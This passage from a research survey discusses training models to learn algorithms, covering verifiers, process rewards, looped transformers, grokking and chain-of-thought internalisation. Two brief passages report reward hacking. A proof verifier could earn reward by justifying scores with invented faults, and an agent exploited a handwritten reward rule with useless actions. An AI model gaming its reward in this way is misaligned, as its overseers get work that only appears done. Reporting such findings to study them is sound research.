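Later in 2025, DeepSeek researchers returned to judging the reasoning itself. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes training a verifier that reads a proof, lists its faults and scores it 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). Mathematicians scored an initial set of proofs. If their score was $s$ and the verifier's was $s'$, the verifier's reward was $1 - |s' - s|$, provided its report had the right format.

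The verifier could earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score but justifying it with invented faults. The researchers trained another model to check whether the listed faults exist and justify the score. After they added its judgement to the reward, the average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before. The same checking model measured this improvement, so it may be overstated.

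The solver's reward put a weight of 0.76 on the verifier's score for its proof and 0.24 on how well the solver assessed that proof. As the solver improved, its mistakes became harder to find, so the researchers ran the verifier many times on each new proof and kept only the faults that repeated checks confirmed. A proof with enough confirmed reports of faults received the lowest score the verifier had given it, and a proof with no confirmed faults received a 1. The researchers sent the remaining proofs to experts or discarded them. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced human ones entirely.

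The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. For the hardest problems, it started with 64 proofs, each checked 64 times, and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians graded the proofs it selected.

This is good evidence that recognising valid reasoning can be enough, since the verifier needs neither a reference solution nor a known answer. However, each proof receives a single score, so the solver isn't rewarded separately for each step. The process also began with experts who could mark olympiad proofs.

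### Asking whether an agent made progress

Step scores have also returned in the training of agents, which are language models that act over many turns. In *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a general-purpose model that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities. They asked it whether each action had made progress toward completing the task. They gave it no step labels and did not train it further.

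They added the scores to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that gives every step of an attempt the same credit. If $p_k$ is the judge's probability for step $k$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over all steps in eight attempts at the same task, the extra credit is

$$c_k = \frac{p_k - \mu}{\max(\sigma,\, 0.1)}.$$

If the scores have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2, an action that scores 0.9 gets a credit of 3, and one that scores 0.1 gets −1. The credit distinguishes useful actions from useless ones even when all eight attempts at a task fail. In the first round of training on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, all eight attempts failed on 9 of 16 tasks.

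A model with 1.5 billion parameters improved from 66.3% to 90.0% in rooms from the training set and from 63.7% to 92.9% in new rooms. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the success rate rose from 59.1% to 72.2%. Scoring took less than 2% of the training time.

The extra credit also changed how the agents searched. Agents trained without it returned to places they had already searched more often than they tried new ones, and agents trained with it did the opposite. In one task, which was to put a hot cup in a cabinet, the agent trained with the extra credit searched one new place after another, found a cup, heated it and put it away in nine steps. The agent trained on outcomes carried a cup around without heating it until it reached the 50-step limit. Systematic search also worked in unfamiliar rooms, and it is better evidence of a general procedure than a higher score alone.

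The judge's scores were not independent of outcomes, because it had access to whether each attempt had succeeded. The scores also needed an adjustment. In WebShop, the untrained agent often bought the wrong product, which gave buying a low average score, so training with the basic formula would have taught the agent to browse more and buy less. The researchers noticed this before training and compared each action only with others of the same kind. When they replaced the judge with a handwritten rule, the agent learned to exploit the rule with actions that did not help with the task.

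*GPRM* (2026) likewise reports that its process reward model can locate errors in agents' runs as well as in mathematical solutions.

### Step judgement learned from outcomes

Uesato and colleagues observed that an outcome scorer seemed to check steps. In a more recent counterpart, *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained language models to judge complete solutions. The verifier writes out its reasoning, labels every step, then predicts whether the answer is right. Its reward is 1 if that prediction is correct and 0 otherwise, regardless of the step labels.

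The training, called TIPS, used only 3,200 solutions, each marked as right or wrong. The table shows how it affected two models with 4 billion parameters. ProcessBench measures how well a model finds the first mistake in a solution, on a scale from 0 to 100. For AIME and HMMT, which are mathematics competitions, the table gives the percentage of problems that the model solved itself.

| Model | ProcessBench | AIME 2026 | HMMT February 2026 |
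|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.8 | 53.3 | 36.4 |
| After training to solve problems | 62.8 | 55.8 | 33.3 |
| After TIPS | 77.7 | 53.3 | 31.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 60.3 | 80.0 | 53.0 |
| After TIPS | 85.2 | 80.8 | 54.6 |

The models became much better at finding mistakes but hardly any better at solving problems. Recognising and producing valid reasoning can therefore improve separately, as the reply requires. The gain in choosing solutions was also small. When the thinking model picked one of eight solutions, its average accuracy rose from 72.8% to 73.3%, whereas a perfect judge would have reached 78.1%.

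Fan, Cong and colleagues explain the effect with a bound from information theory. Let $D$ be whether the solution is right, $Y$ the true step labels, $R$ what the verifier has extracted from the solution before it starts to think, and $Z$ its written thoughts. If it predicts the outcome wrongly with probability $P_e$, then

$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \;\ge\; H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R).$$

The left-hand side is the information that the thoughts add about the steps. The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the outcome before thinking, minus a penalty for wrong predictions and the uncertainty that would remain even if the verifier knew which steps were valid. Suppose the initial uncertainty is 0.9 bits and the error rate is 5%, which gives a penalty of 0.29 bits. If 0.1 bits of uncertainty would remain once the step labels were known, the thoughts must contain at least 0.51 bits about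 the steps. If 0.6 bits would remain, that minimum falls to 0.01 bits.

The bound is at most one bit because the outcome is either right or wrong. Finding the first mistake among ten steps can require more than three bits, so the bound makes the result plausible but doesn't fully explain it.

The experiments suggest several conditions for the effect:

- **The verifier has to think in writing.** Without written thoughts, training improved Qwen3-4B-Instruct's ProcessBench score by 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 points with them.
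- **It needs some skill at checking steps beforehand.** Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct quickly got better at predicting outcomes, but its step judgements peaked early and then got worse. A version previously trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning improved at both.
- **The outcome has to depend closely on the steps.** In agents' runs, where a failure may come from an action that the agent never took, average accuracy at finding the first error rose by only 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points, to at most 49.1%.

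Two annotators also checked the instruct model's judgements of 60 solutions. The model located the first error correctly in 47 cases and explained it correctly in 38 of those.

### What the judge has to know

Checking only whether each step is valid may not be enough. Lightman and colleagues told their labellers to give the positive label only to correct steps that also make progress. In an early phase of labelling, a solution could continue from a neutral step if no candidate step was positive, and solutions often got stuck in long runs of reasonable statements that made little progress.

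However, judging progress perfectly comes close to having an algorithm. Someone with such a judge could try each possible next step, keep one that the judge approves, and repeat. In sorting, a judge that approves every swap of two neighbours in the wrong order gives a version of bubble sort. For the travelling salesperson problem, a judge that could always determine whether adding a city still allows an optimal tour would let anyone build that tour one city at a time, so it would be as hard to find as a fast algorithm. In hidden-subset parity, a judge needs the hidden subset to check whether a model combined the right two bits.

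The reply is therefore strongest for tasks like proofs, where steps are easy to check but useful ones are hard to find. It also holds when the judge of progress is imperfect, as in ALFWorld, if the solver can learn from the judge's scores without learning to exploit its mistakes.

There is much less evidence that scoring steps leads to a general algorithm than that it raises accuracy. Uesato and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Fan, Zheng and colleagues did not systematically test their solvers on problems longer than those in training. The tests in new ALFWorld rooms come closest to testing generality, but they change the surroundings and not the types of task.

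A process reward model, which scores a solver's steps, must also generalise to new problems. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that the process reward models of the time typically failed on problems harder than those in the standard training sets. If a reward model has learned a shortcut, it may score the same shortcut as correct when a solver uses it.

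## Learning the algorithm from final answers alone

Another reply to the objection is to drop step supervision. With suitable examples and network design, a network trained only on final answers might learn a general algorithm without anyone having to write it down. The networks that learned CLRS tasks without hints are some evidence for this.

### A method read out of the weights

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, which is like adding on a clock with 113 hours. For example, 55 + 71 = 126, and 126 − 113 = 13, so the answer is 13. Each number from 0 to 112 was a single token. The training data consisted of 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, with their answers. It contained no rules of addition and no definition of the modulus, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in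 Large Language Models* (2025) points out.

The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on pairs it hadn't seen, so it had memorised its examples. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. This delayed switch from memorising to generalising is called grokking.

Nanda and colleagues then worked out the network's method from its weights. It treats each number as a rotation around a circle. For a frequency $k$, let $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The network represents $a$ and $b$ by the sines and cosines of the angles $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$, then combines them using identities such as

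$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta.$$

At each frequency $k$, the network scores each possible answer $c$ by $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer. It then adds up the scores over five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). It needs several because a single frequency barely separates some wrong answers from the correct one. For 55 + 71, the wrong answer 21 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.99 at frequency 35.

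When the researchers removed the five frequencies from the network, its accuracy fell to chance. Removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved its performance.

The circular method had been developing gradually before test accuracy jumped. The jump came when weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed the remaining memorised answers. Without such a penalty, the network didn't grok. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a common explanation: a memorising circuit competes with a generalising one, and weight decay favours the more efficient of the two. So the penalty here favours one rule over others that fit the same examples, which the examples alone can't do.

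Final answers alone don't determine which algorithm a network learns. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) cites work that found two algorithms for modular addition, "Clock" and "Pizza", in trained transformers.

This task is also unusually small. The training data covered almost a third of all valid questions, and no question is longer than those used in training. The result shows that training on final answers alone can produce a structured method even when memorising would also fit the training data, but the experiment could not test length generalisation.

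### Repeating the same layers

Longer problems usually need more computation, which a network with a fixed number of layers can't provide. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) used a block of four layers that could run any number of times with the same weights. They trained these "deep thinking" networks on small problems, then ran the block more times on larger ones.

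One task was to output the running parity after every bit of a string. After training on 32-bit strings, the networks solved more than 90% of longer test strings when given extra repeats. Ordinary networks with up to 68 separate layers did far worse. In one example, the repeated network settled its output bits in order from the start of the string, much as a simple program would.

The researchers trained the maze networks on 9 × 9 grids. The networks solved about half of the 13 × 13 mazes with the 20 repeats used in training, and over 70% with five more.

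The training used no separate labels for steps, but its targets were unusually informative. The parity target gave the running parity after each bit, which is exactly what a scratchpad for parity would contain, and the maze target marked every square on the shortest path. Training on only the final parity bit, or only the length of the path, would be a harder test of learning from final answers.

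*Rethinking Deep Thinking* (2024), which develops a more stable version of the design, says the design requires the learned algorithm to be iterative but places no other direct constraint on the class of algorithm.

In early versions, extra repeats eventually made a correct answer worse, a problem called "overthinking". *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (2022) introduced two remedies. Recall gives the network the original input again at every repeat. Progressive training starts some training runs from a partly finished computation, so the network has to make progress from whatever point it starts at. On 512-bit strings, networks with neither remedy solved none of the problems, those with recall alone solved 90%, and those with both solved 97%.

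In *DART*, Tran, Phung and colleagues (2026) tested the approach on larger mazes and chess puzzles, with recall in every network. Their own method softens the target slightly and adds a second network that learns to distinguish the solver's complete solutions from correct ones. The solver then trains to get a higher score from this second network. The table shows percentage accuracy after training on 9 × 9 mazes or easier chess puzzles.

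| Training method | 13 × 13 mazes | 31 × 31 mazes | Chess, best point | Chess, after 50 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9 | 73.9 | 80.8 | 0.9 |
| Progressive | 99.2 | 75.0 | 83.5 | 83.5 |
| DART | 100.0 | 99.9 | 84.8 | 11.1 |
| Progressive and DART | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.6 | 83.5 |

The 73.9% is the average of two runs, one that nearly solved the task and one that levelled off at about 48%, so a good result on slightly larger mazes didn't predict performance on much larger ones. DART fixed this without labels for intermediate steps, which suggests that better training on complete solutions can provide some of the benefits people expect from step labels. DART didn't prevent overthinking in chess, where progressive training was much more effective.

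### Looped transformers

Transformers can repeat their layers too. Fan, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, applied the same block $T(n)$ times to an input of length $n$, and compared the output with the correct answer only after the last repeat:

$$x \;\to\; \underbrace{M_\theta(M_\theta(\cdots M_\theta(x)\cdots))}_{T(n)\ \text{times}} \;\to\; \text{answer}.$$

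For parity, $T(n) = n$, so the network trains on the string 101 with three repeats and on 1101 with four. A program that works through 1101 from right to left has computed the parity of 101 after three steps, so the answer for the shorter string matches an intermediate state of the longer one. Since the same weights process both strings, short examples can teach the network what the early repeats should do on longer ones.

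The researchers trained on short inputs first and gradually increased the length to just under 20. The looped transformer then computed parity almost perfectly on strings of more than 40 bits. On binary addition and copying, it was almost perfect on inputs 10 symbols longer than those in training, where an ordinary transformer failed. A version that always repeated its block 20 times also did worse, so sharing weights wasn't enough.

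The designers must instead know how many repeats each training example needs. Fan, Du and colleagues chose tasks with known iterative solutions, so these numbers came from someone who already understood an algorithm. They acknowledge this requirement but note that it is weaker than needing the steps themselves. The number may not have to be exact, since their hand-written solution for addition takes $n+1$ steps and they trained with $n$. At test time, the network can stop at the repeat where its output is most confident.

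### What the loop computes

*Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) examines what looped transformers do at each repeat. In one task, the input gives a starting entity and a list of relations to follow, such as from a person to their employer and then to the employer's city. The researchers used random entities and relations, trained on chains of up to 11 relations, and supervised only the final entity.

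One of their two designs followed that of Fan, Du and colleagues. After each repeat, the network's answer position held the correct current entity, even on chains of 14 relations. When the researchers replaced this state with one from another example, the network usually applied the next relation in the original chain to the new entity, as it would if it were following the steps and not merely matching them. So training on answers alone can produce step-by-step execution, at least when the architecture already repeats one operation.

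The procedure broke down on much longer inputs. On 30-token inputs, the network got only 5.5% of steps right over a stretch of steps beyond its training range. Replacing its state with the one from the same point in a 20-token version of the problem raised accuracy to 83.6%. The rule for a single step apparently still worked, but the state the network fed into it had deteriorated.

On some other tasks, the networks generalised to longer inputs without clearly representing every intermediate state. In one, each step multiplies the current number by an input $x_k$, adds 1, and takes the remainder after dividing by $M$:

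$$s_k = (s_{k-1}x_k + 1) \bmod M.$$

If $M = 50$ and the next multiplier is 10, then 3 and 8 both lead to 31, so a network can discard the difference between them and still get the right answer every time. With a prime modulus such as 11, different states stay different unless the multiplier is a multiple of 11. Liang and colleagues found that their networks generalised more often when the task let them discard information. A network may therefore have learned a reliable method even if the intermediate states are missing, and it may answer longer inputs correctly without following the expected steps.

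### Two chains and one reward

These networks keep their intermediate states inside the loop. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) examines whether rewarding the final answer can teach a transformer to write out useful steps.

The input describes two separate chains of $n$ points, with the links in arbitrary order, followed by a starting point. With $n = 4$, the chains might be 3→8→1→6 and 5→2→7→4. If the starting point is 8, the correct answer is 6, the end of its chain. The model writes one point after another until it reaches the end of either chain, and it earns a reward of 1 for the correct end and 0 for the other. The points it passes through don't affect the reward.

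Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve every version of this task by answering immediately. One layer is enough if the model can generate intermediate steps. The direct solution follows the links forward, but a model could also move back and forth along the correct chain for a long time and still earn almost full reward.

Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that training nevertheless favours the direct solution if enough examples are easy. Suppose a fraction $c$ of the training examples start within a fixed distance of the end of their chain, and the others start much farther away. Then after a training time of order

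$$\frac{n^2}{c\,\varepsilon^2},$$

each step follows a link forward with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, wherever the model starts. This includes starting points farther from the end than any in training.

If there are no easy examples, training gets almost nowhere. Suppose every training example starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain's length from the end. Then the distribution of the model's outputs stays within $\varepsilon$ of where it began for a training time of

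$$\varepsilon^2 e^{\kappa n},$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant that doesn't depend on $n$. In practice, this means that training on long chains alone would take impossibly long.

The reason is that an untrained model sometimes jumps to an unrelated point, after which it is equally likely to finish at either end. If $h$ is the probability of at least one such jump, and $S$ is the chance of success without one, the overall chance of success is

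$$(1-h)\,S + \tfrac{1}{2}h.$$

As a simplified example, suppose the model jumps with probability 10% at each step and otherwise moves forward. Three steps from the end, it succeeds about 86% of the time, and reducing the jumps to 9% adds 1.2 percentage points. At 200 steps, it succeeds almost exactly half the time, and the same reduction adds about 0.0000003 percentage points, so the reward gives the model almost no information about how to improve. The signal is strong on short chains, and what the model learns there also works on long ones because the same rule applies at every point.

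The theorem assumes that, before training, the model is already somewhat more likely to move forward than backward. Ran-Milo and colleagues compare this initial ability to what a language model learns in pretraining, its first stage of training on a large body of text. They also assume a simplified one-layer transformer that treats all points alike at first and has fixed weights that let it identify which two points each link connects. In further experiments, they relaxed most of these simplifications and saw the same main effects.

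The guarantee covers longer routes through chains of the same length, but not longer chains, because the model has no tokens for the extra points and links.

### Easy, hard and mixed problems

Ran-Milo and colleagues also ran experiments with language models on systems of equations. A simple problem might be to find $c$ given $a = 4$, $b = a + 3$ and $c = 2b$. Harder problems take more reasoning, and each variable can depend on several others. The reward depended on the final answer and on using the required output format.

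They trained two models. One, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, had 3 billion parameters and broad language training but no practice on this task. The other had already learned from written solutions to simpler problems of the same kind. The table shows accuracy on the hardest problems, which had a complexity of 15 for Qwen and 20 for the other model.

| Model | Problems used for rewards | Accuracy on the hardest problems |
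|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Complexity 15 only | 52.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Complexity 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Complexity 1 to 10 | 91.6% |
| Pretrained on simpler solutions | Complexity 20 only | 43.2% |
| Pretrained on simpler solutions | Complexity 1 to 20 | 84.8% |
| Pretrained on simpler solutions | Complexity 1 to 17 | 78.7% |

Both models did much better after training on a mixture, even one that left out the hardest problems. A mixture is also more varied, which could explain the gain, so Ran-Milo and colleagues compared training sets with the same number of difficulty levels, share of the hardest problems and training budget. Including simple problems still improved accuracy substantially.

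They then tested Qwen on problems where the relevant variables form a single chain. Another language model labelled 100 of Qwen's correct solutions. In 98 of them, Qwen traced the chain back from the question to a known value, then calculated forward, although training had not directly rewarded this order.

The theorem holds even when every training example is easy, but in these experiments, training only on very simple problems did not prepare the models for the hardest ones. This may be because a pretrained model can solve very simple problems without writing useful steps, so rewarding correct answers does little to encourage those steps. The one-layer model in the theorem is less able to solve problems without them.

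Training on hard problems alone also did better than the theorem might suggest, reaching 52.9% rather than failing completely. A pretrained model may already be able to solve some hard problems, so it can earn rewards without easy examples.

### Can easier problems replace step labels?

In the two-chain task, the easy problems are parts of the hard ones. Any route from 3 to 6 in the example passes through 8 and 1, and the training data may include separate problems that start at those points. Training on their final answers rewards the same moves that the longer problem requires, even though its steps aren't labeled. Short strings help looped transformers in a similar way.

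Problems graded by difficulty can therefore indirectly provide some of the guidance that step labels give. The supervisor has to provide answers at several levels, but doesn't have to show how to get from one level to the next. This requires less knowledge, although someone still has to recognise which problems are easier.

Hidden-subset parity shows how much the choice of problems can matter. When the inputs are strings of 128 random bits, each example gives gradient descent almost no useful information. But if a string contains a single 1, the answer is 1 if the position of that 1 is in the secret subset and 0 otherwise. The answers to all 128 such strings reveal the whole subset, even if the supervisor can only look answers up and doesn't know which positions matter. A network would still have to learn how to combine the positions on ordinary strings.

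The approach fails if no problems are easier in a useful way. Pseudorandom functions, for example, stay unpredictable even to someone who can choose the questions, so choosing questions carefully can't replace access to the steps.

### Training on a model's own answers

Graded difficulty can help even when nobody has answers to the harder problems. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) describes a model that first learns from short problems with known answers. It then answers slightly harder problems, trains on its own answers, and repeats this with harder ones. The paper reports that an unmodified transformer trained this way generalised to far longer problems in arithmetic, mazes and string manipulation.

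This method relies on the model being right most of the time on problems just beyond its training range. According to the paper, the difficulty has to increase on a careful schedule. The model's answers are also filtered by length and by majority vote before it is trained on them. Without these precautions, wrong answers can enter the training data, cause more mistakes in the next round and build up into what the paper calls an "error avalanche".

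Filtering doesn't remove the need for a correct rule. If all the answers to a 60-digit sum omit the same carry, they agree and have the expected length, so the model would train on the mistake. An independent check, even an imperfect one, could catch errors that a vote among similar answers would miss.

### What pretraining supplies

DeepSeek-R1 is the best-known example of a model developing detailed reasoning under outcome rewards. According to Ran-Milo and colleagues, rewarding only correct final answers can lead such a model to write long chains of thought.

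But the rewards can strengthen only solutions that the model sometimes produces. If it solves a problem once in 50 attempts, a batch of 16 independent attempts has about a 28% chance of containing at least one success. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, that chance falls to 0.0016%. When every attempt in a batch fails, a reward that depends only on the answer is the same for all of them, so training can't favor the better attempts.

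Pretraining makes those first successes more likely. A language model's pretraining text typically includes proofs, textbook examples and other worked solutions written by people. The model learns to predict each next token in these solutions, so its loss includes the intermediate steps as well as the answer. Trace supervision uses the same loss, but the procedures in pretraining text vary from one writer to another and don't have to come from the task on which the model is later rewarded.

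So DeepSeek-R1 is evidence that a model can improve on the solutions it has imitated without being given more step labels. It doesn't show that the model could have learned to reason without ever seeing steps, because its pretraining data included steps written by humans. To measure how much those steps contributed, researchers would need to pretrain a comparable model without them.

Experiments by Ran-Milo and colleagues give a partial answer on a smaller scale. Their second model had learned from step-by-step solutions, but only for problems simpler than those used for rewards. Outcome rewards then extended what it had learned to the harder problems. Step supervision on easy problems can therefore be combined with outcome supervision on hard ones, so nobody has to write solutions to the hardest problems.

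### An algorithm that nobody could demonstrate

The 3-SAT results of October 2026 directly challenge the idea that a supervisor must know an algorithm before a model can find it. They include an algorithm that refuted the exponential time hypothesis. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi had introduced the hypothesis in 1999, according to Computational Complexity, and many other hardness results depended on it.

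Anthropic reports that an internal Claude research model found the core of its algorithm on October 16 with no human input, after writing 14 million tokens. Researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. The algorithm also counts how many assignments satisfy a formula, which is harder than deciding whether any assignment does.

Nobody knew this algorithm beforehand, so nobody could have written an execution trace of it for the model to imitate. But the model might have learned from the steps of other proofs and algorithms and combined what it learned in a new way. Anthropic's account of the discovery doesn't describe the model's training, so we can't tell from the result whether outcome rewards, step scores, imitation or some mixture of them made the discovery possible.

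It does show that the objection's second premise is too narrow. According to that premise, useful steps require an algorithm for the task itself, but a model can learn general methods from problems that people know how to solve and use them to find an algorithm that people don't know.

Unlike a network that has learned to add or sort, the model also wrote its algorithm down, and a formal proof in the Lean language shows that the algorithm is correct on every formula, however long. An ordinary program can execute the algorithm, so the model doesn't have to do so reliably itself. For a task like this, a model can discover a general algorithm even if its own step-by-step calculations would fail on long inputs.

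## The cost of writing the steps out, and whether they can be dropped

When a language model runs an algorithm itself, writing out the steps adds to the cost of every answer.

For two $n$-digit numbers, the addition scratchpad of Nye and colleagues contains

$$(n+1)\left(\tfrac{3}{2}n + 1\right)$$

digits, including the carries.

| Digits in each number | Digits in the answer | Digits in the scratchpad |
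|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 or 4 | 22 |
| 20 | 20 or 21 | 651 |
| 100 | 100 or 101 | 15,251 |

Most of these digits are copies from the line above. Writing only the new digit and the carry for each column would take about 200 digits for a 100-digit sum. But the model would then have to find the right column in a long question, which seems to have contributed to the failures of Anil and colleagues' parity models.

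*From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) measured how much writing out the steps slows multiplication. For two nine-digit numbers, the steps took 246 tokens and the answer 19. GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 117 million parameters, took about 11 times as long to answer with the steps as without them. Extra hardware can't easily remove this delay, because the model has to finish each token before it can start the next.

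Writing the steps as text also means doing them one at a time. In hidden-subset parity with 64 secret positions, the tree has 63 steps but only six levels, and the steps within a level don't depend on one another. A network that handled a whole level at once would need six rounds, while a model that writes the steps needs 63 tokens in a row.

Writing the steps out in words may also use the network's computation inefficiently. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) notes that most tokens in a written argument only keep the sentences fluent, while a few require difficult planning, yet the model spends almost the same amount of computation on each.

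### How much work fits into one token

Each layer of a transformer works in parallel on the results of the layer below. A 12-layer model can therefore do about 12 rounds of computation, each depending on the one before, before it writes its first token, however long the question is. When it writes an intermediate result and reads it back, it gets another 12 rounds.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out what this adds for inputs of length $n$. The first row of the table comes from earlier work.

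| Number of written steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, which circuits can solve in a fixed number of parallel rounds, however long the input |
| Proportional to $\log n$ | At most slightly more: only problems that a computer can solve with working memory proportional to $\log n$ |
| Proportional to $n$ | Everything that a finite automaton can compute, and some harder problems |
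| Any polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The positive results come from showing that $t$ written steps can imitate $t$ steps of a Turing machine. Merrill and Sabharwal assume that the network's numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the text length. The positive results also need an idealised form of attention that averages equally over the tokens it selects, and a slightly modified normalisation step. The claim that a transformer without written steps can't imitate every automaton depends on the unproven but widely believed conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than the class NC¹. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results still place transformers without written steps inside TC⁰.

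*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proved a similar result for circuits. By writing $T$ tokens, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute anything that a circuit of $T$ logic gates can. Each token is the output of one gate. The label for each position specifies the next gate and where to find its inputs, so the model looks up two earlier values, combines them and writes the result.

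Li and colleagues keep the precision fixed and let the network's vectors grow with the logarithm of the input length. They also allow a different network for each length, so their theorem doesn't provide one general algorithm. Both papers show only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them.

Writing the steps out provides extra targets in training and extra computation when the model is used. Li and colleagues separated these two effects in an experiment. One group of models wrote the steps out. Another group was trained with the same intermediate results as targets at the input positions, but never wrote them or read them back.

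One task was to track five objects through a series of reorderings. Models that wrote the steps did well, while those trained with only the extra targets mostly scored around 20%, the same as guessing. On addition modulo 7, which is easy to do in parallel, the extra targets were enough for shallow networks at moderate lengths. So when a task needs serial computation, better supervision can't replace it.

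Extra layers can sometimes replace the written steps. *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (2025) describes a task that a transformer can solve with a fixed number of layers and $n$ written tokens, or with no written tokens and a number of layers proportional to $\log n$. Other tasks may need many more layers. In iterated squaring, the model repeatedly squares a number and keeps the remainder after dividing by $p$. Cryptographers conjecture that, for suitable choices of $p$, no parallel method is much faster than doing the squarings one at a time. If they are right, the number of layers would have to grow almost as fast as the number of squarings.

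Multiplication is different because, as Li and colleagues note, it belongs to TC⁰. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can therefore multiply numbers of any length without writing out the steps, as long as its vectors get wider as the numbers get longer. If training on answers alone doesn't produce such a network, the failure comes from the training rather than from a limit on what the transformer can compute.

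### Deleting the steps a few at a time

Internalisation first trains a model to write out the steps, then trains it to answer without them. Deng and colleagues begin with a model that writes out a full multiplication, then gradually delete the steps from its training text. For 12 × 34, the steps are the partial products 48 and 360, and every number appears with its units digit first.

| Stage | Steps in the training text | Answer |
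|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 2 | + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 4 | 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 6 | – | 8 0 4 |

If the steps contain $m$ tokens and the first $s$ are gone, the loss is

$$-\log p_\theta(y, z_{s+1}, \dots, z_m \mid x).$$

At $s = 0$ this is trace supervision, and at $s = m$ only the answer loss remains. The last stage therefore has the same objective as training on answers from the start, but the model begins it with weights learned in the earlier stages.

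The table shows the percentage of answers that GPT-2 Small got exactly right.

| Training | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 | 7 × 7 | 9 × 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps written out | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Answers only | 29 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Steps internalised | 100 | 95 | 95 | 99 |

The internalised model was as fast as the one trained only on answers. An earlier method, from *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), trained one network to predict the hidden states of another that wrote out its steps. Deng and colleagues report that this method reached 97% at four digits but only 10% at five.

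The training is delicate. Deng and colleagues removed eight tokens per pass through the data, and training did not converge when they tried sixteen. Removing tokens from the end of the steps worked much worse than removing them from the beginning. Of two runs on nine-digit multiplication that differed only in their random seed, one succeeded and one failed.

On grade-school word problems, Mistral-7B got 68% right with written steps, 51% after internalisation and 38% after training on answers alone. For Phi-3, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, internalisation raised accuracy only from 28% to 31%, while it got 74% right with written steps.

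At eleven digits, GPT-2 Small still needed some of the steps written out. With those, it got over 70% of the answers right and ran four times as fast as when it wrote out every step. The model was always tested on numbers of the same length as those it was trained on, so even its 99% accuracy at nine digits doesn't show that it had learned a general algorithm.

Training on intermediate steps may not be the only way to overcome the failure, either. Deng and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-2 Small learned to multiply numbers of up to 14 digits from a mixture of shorter and longer problems, using a method specific to arithmetic.

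*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that gradual deletion can work for hidden-subset parity. The training schedule deletes one level of the tree at a time. With 64 secret positions, it has six stages of one gradient update each, and a six-layer transformer learns to compute one level per layer. The number of examples needed is polynomial in the input length. In an experiment with 16 secret positions out of 30, a four-layer network reached 100% accuracy, and each layer's attention settled on the correct pairs.

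The proof relies on knowledge that the designers build into the network. A fixed switch assigns each layer to its level of the tree, and a mask restricts attention to lower levels. As in Kim and Suzuki's work, the network can already compute the parity of two bits. It also keeps blank positions where the steps used to be and uses them as workspace, though it fills them all in a single pass.

### What the multiplying network had learned

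In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on four-digit multiplication. A two-layer network trained on written steps that were gradually deleted got every test problem right. The same design got about 1% right when trained only on answers, and a 12-layer version trained that way did no better.

The network trained on answers failed on the middle digits of the product. It wrote the units digit first. It soon learned the first two digits it wrote and the last one, learned the third later, and never learned the fourth to the seventh.

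The middle digits depend on the most information. Let $a_i$ and $b_j$ be the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right starting at 0. Column $k$ of the product has the running sum

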